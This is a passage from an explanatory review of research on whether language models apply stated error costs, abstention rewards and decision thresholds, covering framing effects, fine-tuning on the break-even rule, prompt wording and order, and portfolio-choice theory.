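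Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, changed one payoff at a time for GPT-5 mini. They made the model guess after each abstention to see whether abstaining had prevented an error. When a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, the model should have answered only if it was at least 70% confident. It abstained on 48% of the questions it would have got wrong. A penalty of 100 points raises the required confidence to 99.4%, but the model abstained on about the same share, 47%.

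Increasing the reward for abstaining to 40 points had a larger effect, raising the share to 78%. Abstaining was then worth 40 times as much as a correct answer, so the model should never have answered. It still answered 68% of the questions it was able to get right. Moon suggests that the presence of a reward for abstaining matters more than its size. This would reconcile the result with the flat response to t, since t is itself a reward for abstaining.

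In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) tested newer commercial models on multiple-choice mathematics questions. They removed the correct option from each question, so that abstaining was always right. A correct answer would have earned 4 points. Among questions that each model had reliably solved in their original form, raising the penalty for a wrong choice from 0.5 to 1 or 2 points changed the share of wrong choices by at most 1.5 percentage points in each of six models. Telling the models that there might be no valid option reduced that share by 8 to 30 percentage points compared with stating the penalty alone.

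These penalties are a mild test because they require confidence of only 11%, 20% and 33% to answer, and a model that recognises that every option is wrong should abstain at all three. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 19% and 10% of the questions they had reliably solved, but Kim and Jung tested them only with a penalty of 1, so these figures don't show how either model responds to a change in the penalty.

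Measures of how often models guess by default also don't show whether models adjust to a stated penalty. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions in six fields, to compare how reliably models answer from memory. Two models can guess at very different rates on such a test but respond equally well or badly to a higher penalty.

There is some evidence that stronger models do respond to stated penalties. Moon reports that in a 2026 case study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. The study's prompt included the threshold as well as the payoffs, which may partly explain why these models responded more than those in RiskEval.

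### Applying the rule outside the model

The last column of the RiskEval table shows the effect of having software withhold every answer whose stated confidence is below the threshold, an external cut-off like the one in the triage experiment. On GPQA Diamond at penalties of 10 and above, this would have raised GPT-5-mini's utility from −0.18 to 0.007 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.06 to 0.007, barely better than abstaining on every question. On HLE, it left all ten models below zero, because even software that applies the rule perfectly relies on the model's stated confidence.

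Moon first corrected the models' confidence. In a fresh conversation, each model judged whether its own answer was right, and Moon recorded the probability it gave to "right". Moon then used questions with known answers to convert these raw probabilities into actual chances of being correct. With the corrected numbers, the software submitted 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The models that could reply "I abstain" answered 7% to 9% of questions at all three thresholds.

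This method guarantees that fewer answers are submitted as the threshold rises, but it does not guarantee a higher score. At a threshold of 50%, the software scored clearly higher than the models' own decisions. At 75%, the difference was too small to be sure of. At 90%, the difference was small, and both policies scored close to what always abstaining would score. Without the correction, the software did worse than always abstaining at 75%.

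The correction also depends on the questions used to derive it. When Moon derived it from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the software submitted too many answers and scored below always abstaining at 75%. When the correction was derived from PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the software was too cautious but still beat the models' own decisions at 50%. For OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, 100 questions with known answers were too few to make the method worthwhile at 75%, but 200 gave a small gain.

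Moon then tried to train OLMo 3 to follow the threshold itself, using examples at 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a threshold it hadn't been trained on, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds instead of two mostly removed such reversals, and the model answered 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. At 75% it still did no better than always abstaining. The model also lost most of its caution when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the 75% prompt, answering 93% of questions instead of 5%.

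## The same costs described in eight different ways

Moon's trained model lost most of its caution when the prompt also asked for a short reply, so wording unrelated to the stakes can weaken a model's response to them. In an October 2026 training study, Yamin and colleagues tested the effect of wording systematically by keeping the evidence and costs fixed and describing each decision in eight ways, for example as an intervention, an insurance policy or a bet.

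They chose small models, the largest with 12 billion parameters, because some organisations have to keep their data on their own computers or cannot afford a large model for every decision. Three came from Google's Gemma 4 family (E2B, E4B and 12B) and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family (2B, 4B and 9B).

### One student, eight framings

The cases came from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam. Yamin and colleagues turned ten records from each dataset into short written descriptions. They combined these 200 cases with eight framings and five pairs of error costs, whose break-even probabilities range from 9.1% to 90.9%. Asking each question twice brought the total to 16,000 decision prompts. None of the prompts included the break-even probability.

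One case describes a 27-year-old student without a scholarship who passed none of nine courses over two semesters. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or 9.1%.

The same decision can be written as a bet. A bookmaker offers to take a bet of 100 that the student will drop out. If the student does, the bettor gets the 100 back and wins another 1,000. Otherwise, the bettor loses the 100. Betting mistakenly therefore costs 100, and declining mistakenly costs the 1,000 that the bet would have won.

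The same costs can also be written as a choice of fee. The model can take a flat 100 for handling the case, or work on contingency and receive 1,100 only if the student drops out. Contingency pays 100 less than the flat fee if the student stays, and the flat fee pays 1,000 less than contingency if the student drops out. The threshold is again 9.1%. The table gives the amounts for this case in all eight framings.

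| Class | Framing | Acting means | Holding means | What the prompt states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective action | Intervention | intervene | hold | costs 100, averts a loss of 1,100 |
| Protective action | Insurance | buy protection | go uninsured | premium of 100, payout of 1,100 |
| Hedge | Betting | bet yes | decline | stake of 100, net win of 1,000 |
| Hedge | Trading | buy a contract | pass | price of 100, net profit of 1,000 |
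| Sure or contingent payoff | Contingency | work on contingency | take the flat fee | 1,100 if the event occurs, or 100 for certain |
| Sure or contingent payoff | Holdout | hold out | cash out | 1,100 if the event occurs, or 100 for certain |
| Abstract ratio | Loss ratio | act | hold | a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm |
| Abstract ratio | Utility ratio | act | hold | acting correctly earns 10 times as much as holding correctly |

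The stated loss in the intervention framing is 1,100 because intervening itself costs 100. If the student drops out, someone who does not intervene is therefore 1,000 worse off than someone who does.

### Measuring the two errors

Yamin and colleagues measured belief shift as the average absolute difference between the probability a model gave from the evidence alone and the one it reported with its choice. They measured misapplied costs as the share of choices that contradict the probability reported in the same answer. A model that changes its probability to fit its choice can score zero on misapplied costs, and only the belief-shift measure would detect the change.

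Part of the gap is random variation, which Yamin and colleagues estimated by asking the same questions again. Independent sources of variation add up as squares, so they calculated the remaining shift as

excess shift = √(measured gap² − gap expected from noise²)

If the measured gap is 15 points and noise alone would produce 10, subtracting the squares and taking the square root gives an excess of 11.2 points, whereas simple subtraction gives 5. In the software-review experiment, Kudum and colleagues subtracted the variation between repeated answers from the shifts they measured, which left only 2 to 7 points. The squared method would give larger figures for the same models, so their results can't be compared directly with those for the small models. Yamin and colleagues describe their noise estimate as approximate, partly because about half of the repeated direct answers were identical.

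### Choices before training

When the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, between a quarter and a half of each model's choices contradicted its own stated probability. Choosing by coin toss would contradict it half the time. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones. Changing the payoffs also shifted the probabilities the models reported by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond noise, although the evidence had not changed.

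Some of the contradictions may reflect caution about risk. If the student has a 15% chance of dropping out, the contingency fee is worth 165 on average, but a cautious person might still prefer the guaranteed flat fee of 100. The same caution would favour paying 100 for insurance against a 15% chance of losing 1,100. Caution therefore leads to acting in the insurance framing and holding in the fee framing, where holding is scored as an error. In the direct format, only the two abstract framings include an instruction to choose by expected cost or reward.

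The roles in the prompts could also affect the choices. Each prompt keeps the professional role that goes with its dataset, so one prompt tells the model it is a cardiologist and then asks it to bet on whether a patient has heart disease. A model might decline that bet because of its role, regardless of the odds.

Not every belief shift is clearly a mistake. A bookmaker who offers ten to one on an event probably considers it unlikely, and an insurance premium carries similar information. The study treats all payoffs as irrelevant to the probability, but the prompts do not say that the bookmaker or the insurer knows nothing about the case. This explanation does not apply to the abstract framings, which state only the relative costs or rewards. The averages combine all the framings, so they cannot show how much of the shift came from models treating odds or premiums as evidence.

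Step-by-step reasoning sharply reduced misapplied costs in some models. When the prompt asked Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B to estimate the probability and then compare the options' expected values, they contradicted themselves on only 5% to 8% of choices. The other three models still did so on 15% to 50%, even when the prompt included a worked example. Model size doesn't fully explain the difference, because Gemma E4B has about twice as many parameters as Qwen 4B and did worse. The reasoning prompt both gave the models room to calculate and told them what to calculate, so the experiment doesn't show which helped.

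The probabilities were harder to stabilise. When the prompt asked for reasoning, with or without the worked example, they still moved by 10 to 27 points beyond noise across the six models. A model can therefore calculate expected value correctly but use a probability that the payoffs have already changed.

Earlier evidence of contradictory choices came from larger models. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models to bet on forecasting questions at prediction-market prices. No model chose the side that matched its own stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. GPT-4o and both Gemini models bet perfectly on a fair coin, so they could do the arithmetic when the probability was obvious. The models could have revised their estimates after seeing the market price, since it is also evidence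 about the event, but this does not readily explain bets against the side that their stated confidence supported.

### Training on the break-even rule

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on examples of coherent decisions. Each training answer contained the model's own probability estimate, based on the evidence alone, and the choice that the break-even rule gives for that probability. They did not consider whether the student actually dropped out when constructing these answers, because they wanted the choices to be consistent with the model's own estimate. One version of the training used answers without reasoning, and the other used written reasoning that ended with a calculation of the payoffs.

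Five subjects, including wildfires, gamma-ray telescope images and heart disease, appeared only in the tests. Each training run also left out two of the eight framings. In half of the runs, these two made up a whole class. For example, if betting and trading were left out, the model had no training on hedges. In the other half, the two framings came from different classes, so a model that hadn't trained on betting had still trained on trading.

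Training on bare answers reduced misapplied costs for all six models, and the improvement carried over to new subjects. For five of the models, the error rate on new subjects was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. The models made more errors when a framing was new, and more still when its whole class was new. In the latter case, they made errors in 16% to 43% of choices, which was still fewer than before training.

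Training on written reasoning produced the most consistent choices on familiar framings, where Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the costs less than 2% of the time. But when a class of framings was new, Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B did worse than they had with a plain reasoning prompt before training. Qwen 4B and 9B could already do the calculation fairly reliably, and training seems to have made their calculation depend on the descriptions used in the examples.

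Belief shifts showed the opposite pattern. Training on bare answers cut the shift to between 2 and 12 points beyond noise. New framings added at most 2 points, but new subjects doubled or tripled the shift. This may be because the models learned typical probabilities for each subject from the training answers, which gave them a stable estimate for loans or spam but not for wildfires.

### Learning a procedure or a format

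A model that had learned the full procedure would calculate how much worse each mistake makes the outcome, compute the threshold and compare it with the probability. It could apply the procedure to a bet even if all its training examples were about insurance, provided it interpreted the terms of the bet correctly.

A model could also do well on the training examples with a shortcut. In the insurance and flat-fee framings, dividing the certain amount by the uncertain one gives the correct threshold, since 100/1,100 is 9.1%. In the betting framing, the stated win excludes the stake, so the same division gives the wrong threshold. When the two errors cost the same, for example, the stake and the win are both 100, and the shortcut gives a threshold of 100% instead of the correct 50%.

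Another shortcut would be to choose the guaranteed amount whenever the event is likely. This works for insurance, where acting means paying a guaranteed amount (the premium), but it gives the wrong answer for the flat fee, where acting means giving up a guaranteed payment.

Yamin and colleagues did not identify what their models had learned, but the errors fit rules of this kind. Such a rule still works when the subject changes from loans to wildfires, but it can fail when the payoffs are described differently. Training on trading prompts should also help with betting prompts, because both state a net gain.

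The six framings used in training, drawn from three or four classes, may have been too few. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, found that models fine-tuned on fixed instruction templates kept following those templates, and that more varied training prompts helped models perform well on new instructions. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is training on worked answers, as in the eight-framings study.) *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the wider question of whether SFT mainly teaches models to imitate a format as unsettled. The evidence for imitation includes an experiment in which ten training examples with corrupted content still improved reasoning substantially.

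Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers according to their quality, had a similar limit. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that when they rewarded only good choices, Qwen3-8B chose better but its reported probabilities barely improved. Much of the improvement in its choices also disappeared when it had to state a probability first. The model may have learned to base its choices directly on the evidence, without an estimate it could report.

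In another version, Sun and colleagues rewarded the model for giving an accurate probability and then making a choice that followed from it in the same conversation. This worked best when the test used the same two steps, and less well when the probability and the choice came from separate conversations. Rewarding the two skills in separate exercises improved results in both formats, including at thresholds the model had not seen in training and when it had a third option of deferring the decision. However, all the prompts stated the costs in the same way, so the experiment did not test whether the gains hold when the payoffs are described differently.

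### When a cost is missing

Yamin and colleagues tested whether models detect when a prompt states the cost of one error but omits the cost of the other. In the student case, they replaced the cost of unnecessary support with a sentence of similar length, "The intervention takes about 45 minutes to carry out." The model had to report a probability, identify the missing cost and make no decision. Half of the prompts were complete, and the rest omitted the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss or both.

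Untrained models that answered directly identified the situation correctly on 11% to 43% of items. A model that always replied that the information was complete would have scored 50%, so the untrained models must also have failed on many complete prompts, either by reporting a gap that wasn't there or by giving no usable answer. Reasoning and a worked example helped the larger models, but no score exceeded 87%.

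Models trained on bare answers reliably detected missing information but still misapplied the costs on many complete items. The researchers therefore combined two models. The first, trained on bare answers, decided whether anything was missing. If it found the prompt complete, a second model, trained on written reasoning about complete cases only, made the decision. The table compares this system with single models trained for the whole task. End-to-end accuracy requires correctly judging whether information is missing and, for complete items, making a choice that fits the reported probability.

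| System | Correct about missing information | Misapplied costs, complete items | End-to-end accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, bare answers | 85–99.7% | 12–27% | 78–94% |
| One model, written reasoning | 59–93% | 9–50% | below bare answers for every model |
| Two models | 85–99.7% | 2–18% | 88–99% for five of six models |

For the sixth model, Gemma E2B, the two-model system came within two points of the single model trained on bare answers. Before training, no model exceeded 30% when answering directly.

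The high recognition scores may be largely due to the wording of the test. In all eight framings, the sentence that gives a cost says that one option "leaves you" some amount "worse off" than the other, and the substitute sentences never do. A program that searched for this phrase after "If the event occurs" and "If the event does not occur" could label every item correctly without understanding costs. Recognizing the costs would be harder if a user simply wrote "false alarms are expensive." The two-model system also had help that a real product would lack, because the second model received the complete cases rewritten in the style of its training examples.

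A good adviser also would not always need to refuse to decide. If the student has a 90% chance of dropping out and a miss costs 1,000, support is the right choice unless unnecessary support costs more than 9,000, which is unlikely for a 45-minute intervention. The test would still mark a recommendation to intervene as wrong. The model would be more useful if it reported the range of costs over which its recommendation holds.

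Larger models also have trouble with missing information. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) found that frontier models answered solvable questions well but often failed to abstain when a question lacked essential information. Some models noted in their reasoning that information was missing and still gave a definite answer. If the model has to give a separate verdict on completeness, as in the two-model system, software can stop the process when the verdict is that information is missing.

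### Larger models and accuracy

The size of the models limits how far the main results apply. Smolin and Wilder tested three equivalent descriptions (a threshold, error costs and a bet) on nine models. Weaker models applied different thresholds depending on the description, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra. This is consistent with the triage results, where some large models responded closely to stated ratios. All of Smolin and Wilder's prompts asked the models to reason before answering.

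Even a large model can misapply costs without reasoning. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the probability and the costs. With reasoning turned off, 87% to 90% of its choices were correct for that probability, but with medium reasoning it applied the costs reliably.

Larger models also remain sensitive to how a prompt words the probability itself. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) described the same probability in different ways, such as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of no success. Across seven models, the recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32% of comparisons. Nearly all changes were to or from "uncertain", and reversals between "yes" and "no" occurred in only 0.6% of comparisons. The prompts stated no error costs, so there was no break-even probability to show which answer was right.

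The eight-framings study also covers only two actions, and it measures only whether a model's choices agree with its own probabilities. A model that gave every case a 50% chance and applied the costs perfectly would make no errors on either measure, but its advice would be useless. Training on a model's own estimates also preserves the mistakes in those estimates.

To measure accuracy as well, Sun and colleagues used cases with a known true probability. Suppose that probability is 30%, a false alarm costs 2 and a miss costs 8, so the threshold for acting is 20%. A model that reports 10% and holds is consistent with its own estimate, but holding has an expected cost of 2.4, compared with 1.4 for acting. Sun and colleagues attribute the extra cost of 1 to the inaccurate probability. If the model had reported 30% and still held, they would have attributed it to the choice. In the hardest version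 of their synthetic task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high reasoning lost more from inaccurate probabilities than from misapplied costs.

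## How wording and order change the effect of a stated priority

The eight framings gave the costs as numbers. People who write prompts often use words alone, such as "a missed case is worse than a false alarm" or "be less optimistic". Such phrases give a direction but no exact threshold.

### Different instructions and different wordings

If a prompt says only that a missed case is worse than a false alarm, the break-even probability could be anywhere below 50%, but if the prompt says a miss is ten times as bad, the break-even probability is 9.1%. A model may therefore be right to choose differently under the two instructions. It may also be right to change nothing when told that misses are worse, if by default it already treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. Swapping the order of the two costs or changing the letter beside an option does not change the instruction, so it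 should not affect the model's choices.

A change in wording is easy to confuse with a change in priority. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of 127 genes with borderline statistical evidence and asked for the 20 most promising. One prompt told the models to use both effect size and statistical evidence, and the other told them to rank mainly by effect size. Riasat treats this as a small change of wording but concedes that it may change the task. The overlap scores imply that the two lists shared 17 genes for GPT-5.2, three for Gemini 3 and all 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. Two random lists of 20 would share about three, but Gemini's low overlap is not necessarily an error, because the genes with the largest effects may not have the strongest evidence. Claude's identical lists are more suspicious because the priority had changed.

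Some models often fail to reverse their judgments when the stated criterion is reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations by reversing the criterion for judging a reply while keeping the conversation and reply the same. The verdict reversed, as it should have, in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama. A model that ignores the criterion will also look stable when the criterion is reworded, so stability under rewording is a good sign only if the model responds to changes in meaning.

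### Telling a model which mistake is worse

Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, tested the plain word "worse" on two yes-or-no tasks: deciding whether a sentence was grammatically acceptable, and deciding whether a clinical-trial abstract supported a claim. To favour precision (the share of positive labels that are correct), they added a sentence saying that wrongly guessing the positive class had worse consequences than wrongly guessing the negative one. To favour recall (sensitivity), they swapped the two classes in that sentence.

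| Model and task | Plain prompt: precision / recall | Precision-favouring prompt | Recall-favouring prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, grammar | 0.914 / 0.877 | 0.910 / 0.890 | 0.869 / 0.929 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, grammar | 0.868 / 0.547 | 0.759 / 0.458 | 0.754 / 0.660 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trial claims | 0.660 / 0.747 | 0.670 / 0.735 | 0.660 / 0.747 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trial claims | 0.338 / 0.976 | 0.312 / 0.928 | 0.324 / 0.976 |

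The recall-favouring prompt worked on the grammar task, where both models found more of the acceptable sentences but lost some precision. It did not change recall on the trial claims. The precision-favouring prompt raised precision only once, by one point. With Llama on the grammar task, it lowered both precision and recall, and false alarms rose by about 75%, judging by the figures. A stricter threshold cannot add false alarms, so the sentence added to the prompt must have made the model's judgements worse.

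Yoon and colleagues wanted a threshold they could adjust, as with an ordinary classifier, and yes-or-no answers do not provide one. They therefore had the models compare items in pairs and rated the items with the Elo system from chess. Each item starts with a rating near 1,000. A win over an equally rated item adds 16 points, and a win over one rated 400 points lower adds about 3. The quality of the ranking levelled off after 10 to 20 rounds. A user can then place an external cut-off anywhere in the ranking.

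With the best cut-off, GPT-4o-mini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.895 to 0.910 on grammar and from 0.701 to 0.753 on trial claims. As in the triage experiment, fitting the cut-offs to the test items inflates these results. The method also requires a lot of computation, since each round takes about as much as classifying every item once.

### A switch instead of a dial

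A verbal instruction can also have far too large an effect. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 2 9B to label 2.1 million news alerts about companies as positive or negative for the share price. With no instruction about optimism, it labelled 67.6% positive. Instructions to be less optimistic, at three strengths, cut that figure to between 0.0% and 0.2%. Instructions to be more optimistic raised it to between 83.2% and 92.6%, though the middle strength produced fewer positive labels than the weakest.

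The team also changed the model's internal activity directly, without changing the prompt. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity down into features that roughly correspond to concepts. They then added multiples of a feature associated with positive sentiment to the model's activity. As they increased the multiple over the range they tested, the share of positive labels rose steadily from 58.4% to 77.4%.

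The milder adjustment preserved more of the labels' information. Chen and colleagues simulated a trading strategy that bought shares with positive news and bet against those with negative news. Its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 4.24 without adjustment and 4.51 after they turned the feature down. The ratio was 0.28 and 1.67 at the two extreme prompt strengths.

The jump may occur because an instruction shifts every item's odds by a large amount at once. Suppose the model gives three alerts a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of being positive. Halving the odds lowers these to 43%, 67% and 90%, so only the first label changes. Dividing the odds by 100 lowers them to about 1%, 4% and 16%, so all three labels become negative. If the words "more negative" cause most of the shift and the percentage attached to them has little effect, 30% and 100% will give nearly the same result.

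The strengths of the two methods are on different scales, which weakens the comparison. A larger internal change might also have removed nearly all the positive labels, and a milder instruction might have removed fewer. But the team found similar jumps in investment choices when it used much finer steps, including with GPT-5.5.

A number in the instruction helps only if it has a clear meaning. A 10:1 cost ratio implies a threshold, but "30% more negative" leaves unclear which alerts the model should relabel. In the triage experiment, the GPT and DeepSeek models with reasoning adjusted fairly smoothly to such ratios, so prompts can shift recommendations gradually when the number has a definite use and the model can reason about how to apply it.

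### Warnings against any mistake

In *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tried to make six models more careful by adding dramatic warnings to their prompts. The models answered multiple-choice questions that included the option "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, the researchers had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so this option was correct. One prompt warned that wrong answers could have "extreme negative impacts that must be prevented at all costs". A stronger one added that the user would be imprisoned and fined for the model's mistakes. The table shows how often the models chose the "I Don't Know" option on the unanswerable questions from MMLU when they answered without writing out their reasoning.

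| Model | No warning | Warning | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26% | 39% | 44% |
| GPT-4 32k | 17% | 26% | 23% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19% | 40% | 31% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13% | 46% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 19% | 71% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2% | 9% | 2% |

The first warning made every model abstain more, but it sometimes sharply reduced accuracy on answerable questions. Mistral 7B's accuracy on these questions fell from 47% to 27%, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell only from 77% to 75%. The stronger warning worked better than the first only for GPT-4 Turbo. Madhusudhan and colleagues suggest that its complexity confused weaker models. The two warnings also set different conditions for abstaining. The first told models to abstain at the "slightest suspicion" that they might not know the answer. The stronger one told them to abstain if they were "unsure", though it also told them to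 answer only when very confident. Some models may have followed the looser "unsure" condition.

Later tests suggest that permission to abstain and the form of the prompt matter more than the severity of the warning. In Moon's test, adding a line that permitted the reply "I abstain" had a much larger effect than raising the threshold. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can recognise invented citations, found that GPT-5.1 never answered "uncertain" under the standard prompt but gave that answer 19.3% of the time when the prompt encouraged it. Shortening the instructions cut the share of genuine citations that GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged from 58.0% to 21.2%. The sample had only 69 genuine citations, but chance alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. These tests did not repeat the 2024 warnings, so they do not show how newer models would respond to them.

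### The order of costs, criteria and options

Few experiments swap the order of two stated costs and change nothing else, and most of the evidence on order comes from tests without stated costs. The eight-framings study comes close to testing whether the effect of a cost depends on wording it as a loss or as a forgone gain. It presents the same ratio both ways, but its averages combine all the framings.

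Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six open models score stories and summaries on four or six criteria at once, and changed the order in which the prompt listed the criteria. The order affected the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion. On a five-point scale, a criterion's average score differed by up to 0.8 points between its best and worst positions. This does not show that a model gives more weight to whichever cost comes first, because each criterion received its own score, whereas a model weighing two error costs makes a single decision based on both.

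In a related test, Xu and colleagues changed the order of the possible scores for a single criterion. Some models favoured scores near the top of the list and others favoured those near the bottom. Telling the models to ignore the order barely reduced this bias. Averaging over several orders brought the scores closer to human ratings for the most biased models, but repeating one order ten times achieved only 8% of that improvement.

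The letters beside the options can also matter. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested models that decide whether to flag content, and swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag". On one set of questions about ethics, the swap lowered Gemma 2 9B's false-alarm rate from 26% to 4% and raised its miss rate from 6% to 46%. Rewording the policy had almost no effect for the same model and questions. From the error rates alone, an experimenter might conclude that the model had responded to a higher stated cost of false alarms. On another set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's false-alarm rate fell from 97% to 33% when the letters were swapped and to 49% when the policy was reworded.

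Small changes to a prompt also affect models' choices in moral dilemmas. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated a study by Takemoto that asked models whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 19.8% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices and 53.2% of Llama 2 7B's. Swapping the scenarios changed 19.3% and 51.7% of the models' choices, in the same order, and rephrasing "Respond with one word only" as a question changed 11.3% and 69.0%. Random variation between answers accounts for part of each figure.

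Oh and Demberg also found that the earlier study had not balanced the order of its scenarios. Some kinds of people appeared about three times as often in one case as in the other, so a model that nearly always chose Case 1 seemed to have moral preferences. With balanced scenarios, some small models showed almost no preference on many of the dimensions, while larger ones, such as GPT-4, were more consistent.

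Rewording a question does not always have a large effect. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B which of two countries it preferred, 20 times per pair, with each country listed first half the time. Paraphrasing the question shifted the model's preferences far less than changing the setting, for example from a news article to a Reddit post.

A developer can also choose whether to put a priority in the system prompt or the user's message. The nearest evidence comes from *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which gave five models 160 rules for writing an essay. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5. Following 160 rules is quite different from weighing one kind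 of error against another, but the mixed results suggest that developers should test placement separately for each model.

### A worked check

Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of an emergency at 20%, and a missed emergency costs five times as much as an unnecessary referral. The break-even probability is 16.7%, so the model should refer the patient. An experimenter can state the costs in three ways:

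- A missed emergency costs 5 and an unnecessary referral costs 1.
- A missed emergency is five times as costly as an unnecessary referral.
- One missed emergency does as much harm as five unnecessary referrals.

Each sentence can also begin with the unnecessary referral, for example "An unnecessary referral is one fifth as costly as a missed emergency." This gives six prompts with the same meaning. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) similarly uses two answer orders and three versions of the judging instructions, but one version is more than a paraphrase because it sets a stricter standard. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) adds the hint "when uncertain, err towards high" to a cost statement in one condition. Such hints are also more than paraphrases, so the experimenter should test them separately.

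The experimenter runs each prompt 20 times in fresh conversations. The table shows invented results.

| Wording | Referrals of 20, missed emergency first | Referrals of 20, unnecessary referral first |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of 5 and 1 | 17 | 12 |
| Five times as costly | 16 | 11 |
| As much harm as five | 18 | 10 |

The model refers the patient in 84 of 120 runs, or 70%. If all six prompts had this referral rate, the number of referrals in each prompt's 20 runs would average 14, with a variance of 20 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2. The squared differences between the actual counts and 14 add up to 58, and dividing by 4.2 gives 13.8. Sampling noise alone would produce a value above 11.1 only about 5% of the time, so the prompts' referral rates probably differ.

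The same calculation can separate order from wording. The two orders total 51 and 33 of 60, and this difference accounts for 12.9 of the 13.8. The three wordings total 29, 27 and 28 of 40, and these differences account for only 0.2. The remaining 0.7 would reflect any tendency for order to matter more with some wordings than others. In this example, order has a clear effect, and the differences between wordings are no larger than expected by chance. With many more prompts, an experimenter can use Levene's test to compare the spread of results with the expected noise, as *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) does.

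Repeating a prompt is informative only if the answers can vary. Riasat set the models' randomness to zero and found almost perfect agreement between runs, but this doesn't show how a paraphrase would change the answer. With randomness at zero, the experimenter needs many patients instead of many runs. Testing several patients is useful even when answers vary, because a change in wording that matters for a patient at 20% may have no effect for one at 98%.

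The experimenter should also reverse the cost ratio to 1:5, which raises the break-even probability to 83% and makes holding the right choice for the same patient. If referrals then fall only from 70% to 65%, the stated costs influence the model much less than the order of the sentence, which moved referrals by 30 points.

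## Investment advice and the client's stated risk tolerance

In the tests of stated costs, the models' most common fault was adjusting their recommendations too little. In investment advice, they may have the opposite problem and rely too heavily on the client's stated risk tolerance. Judging this requires some idea of how much the advice should change, and theory only partly answers that question.

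### What theory prescribes

The economist Robert Merton's 1969 model describes an investor who divides savings between stocks and a safe asset. In its simplest form, the best share to hold in stocks is

stock share = μ / (γ × σ²)

Here μ is the expected excess return, the extra return per year that the investor expects from stocks over the safe asset. The volatility σ is the standard deviation of yearly stock returns, and σ² is their variance. Risk aversion, γ, measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. Someone with a risk aversion of 2 would give up about 1% of their wealth to avoid a coin toss that could add or remove 10% of it, and someone with a risk aversion of 4 would give up about 2%.

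The formula balances return against risk. Each extra dollar in stocks adds the same expected return, but adds more risk the more stock the investor already holds. Compared with the safe asset, a portfolio with a share s in stocks is worth s × μ − ½ × γ × s² × σ² more per year to the investor, and Merton's share maximizes this amount.

If stocks have an excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, the best share to hold in stocks is 77% for a client with a risk aversion of 2 and 39% for a client with a risk aversion of 4. If the second client's risk aversion is misjudged as 2, holding 77% in stocks is no better for that client than holding none, because the penalty for risk cancels the whole extra return.

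A questionnaire answer doesn't determine a client's risk aversion, γ. The Survey of Consumer Finances, a large US household survey, offers four statements, one of which is "Take average financial risks expecting to earn average returns." A client with a γ of 2 and another with a γ of 4 could both choose it. The adviser must also assume a return and a volatility for stocks. Lowering the expected excess return from 5% to 4% reduces the second client's share in stocks from 39% to 31%.

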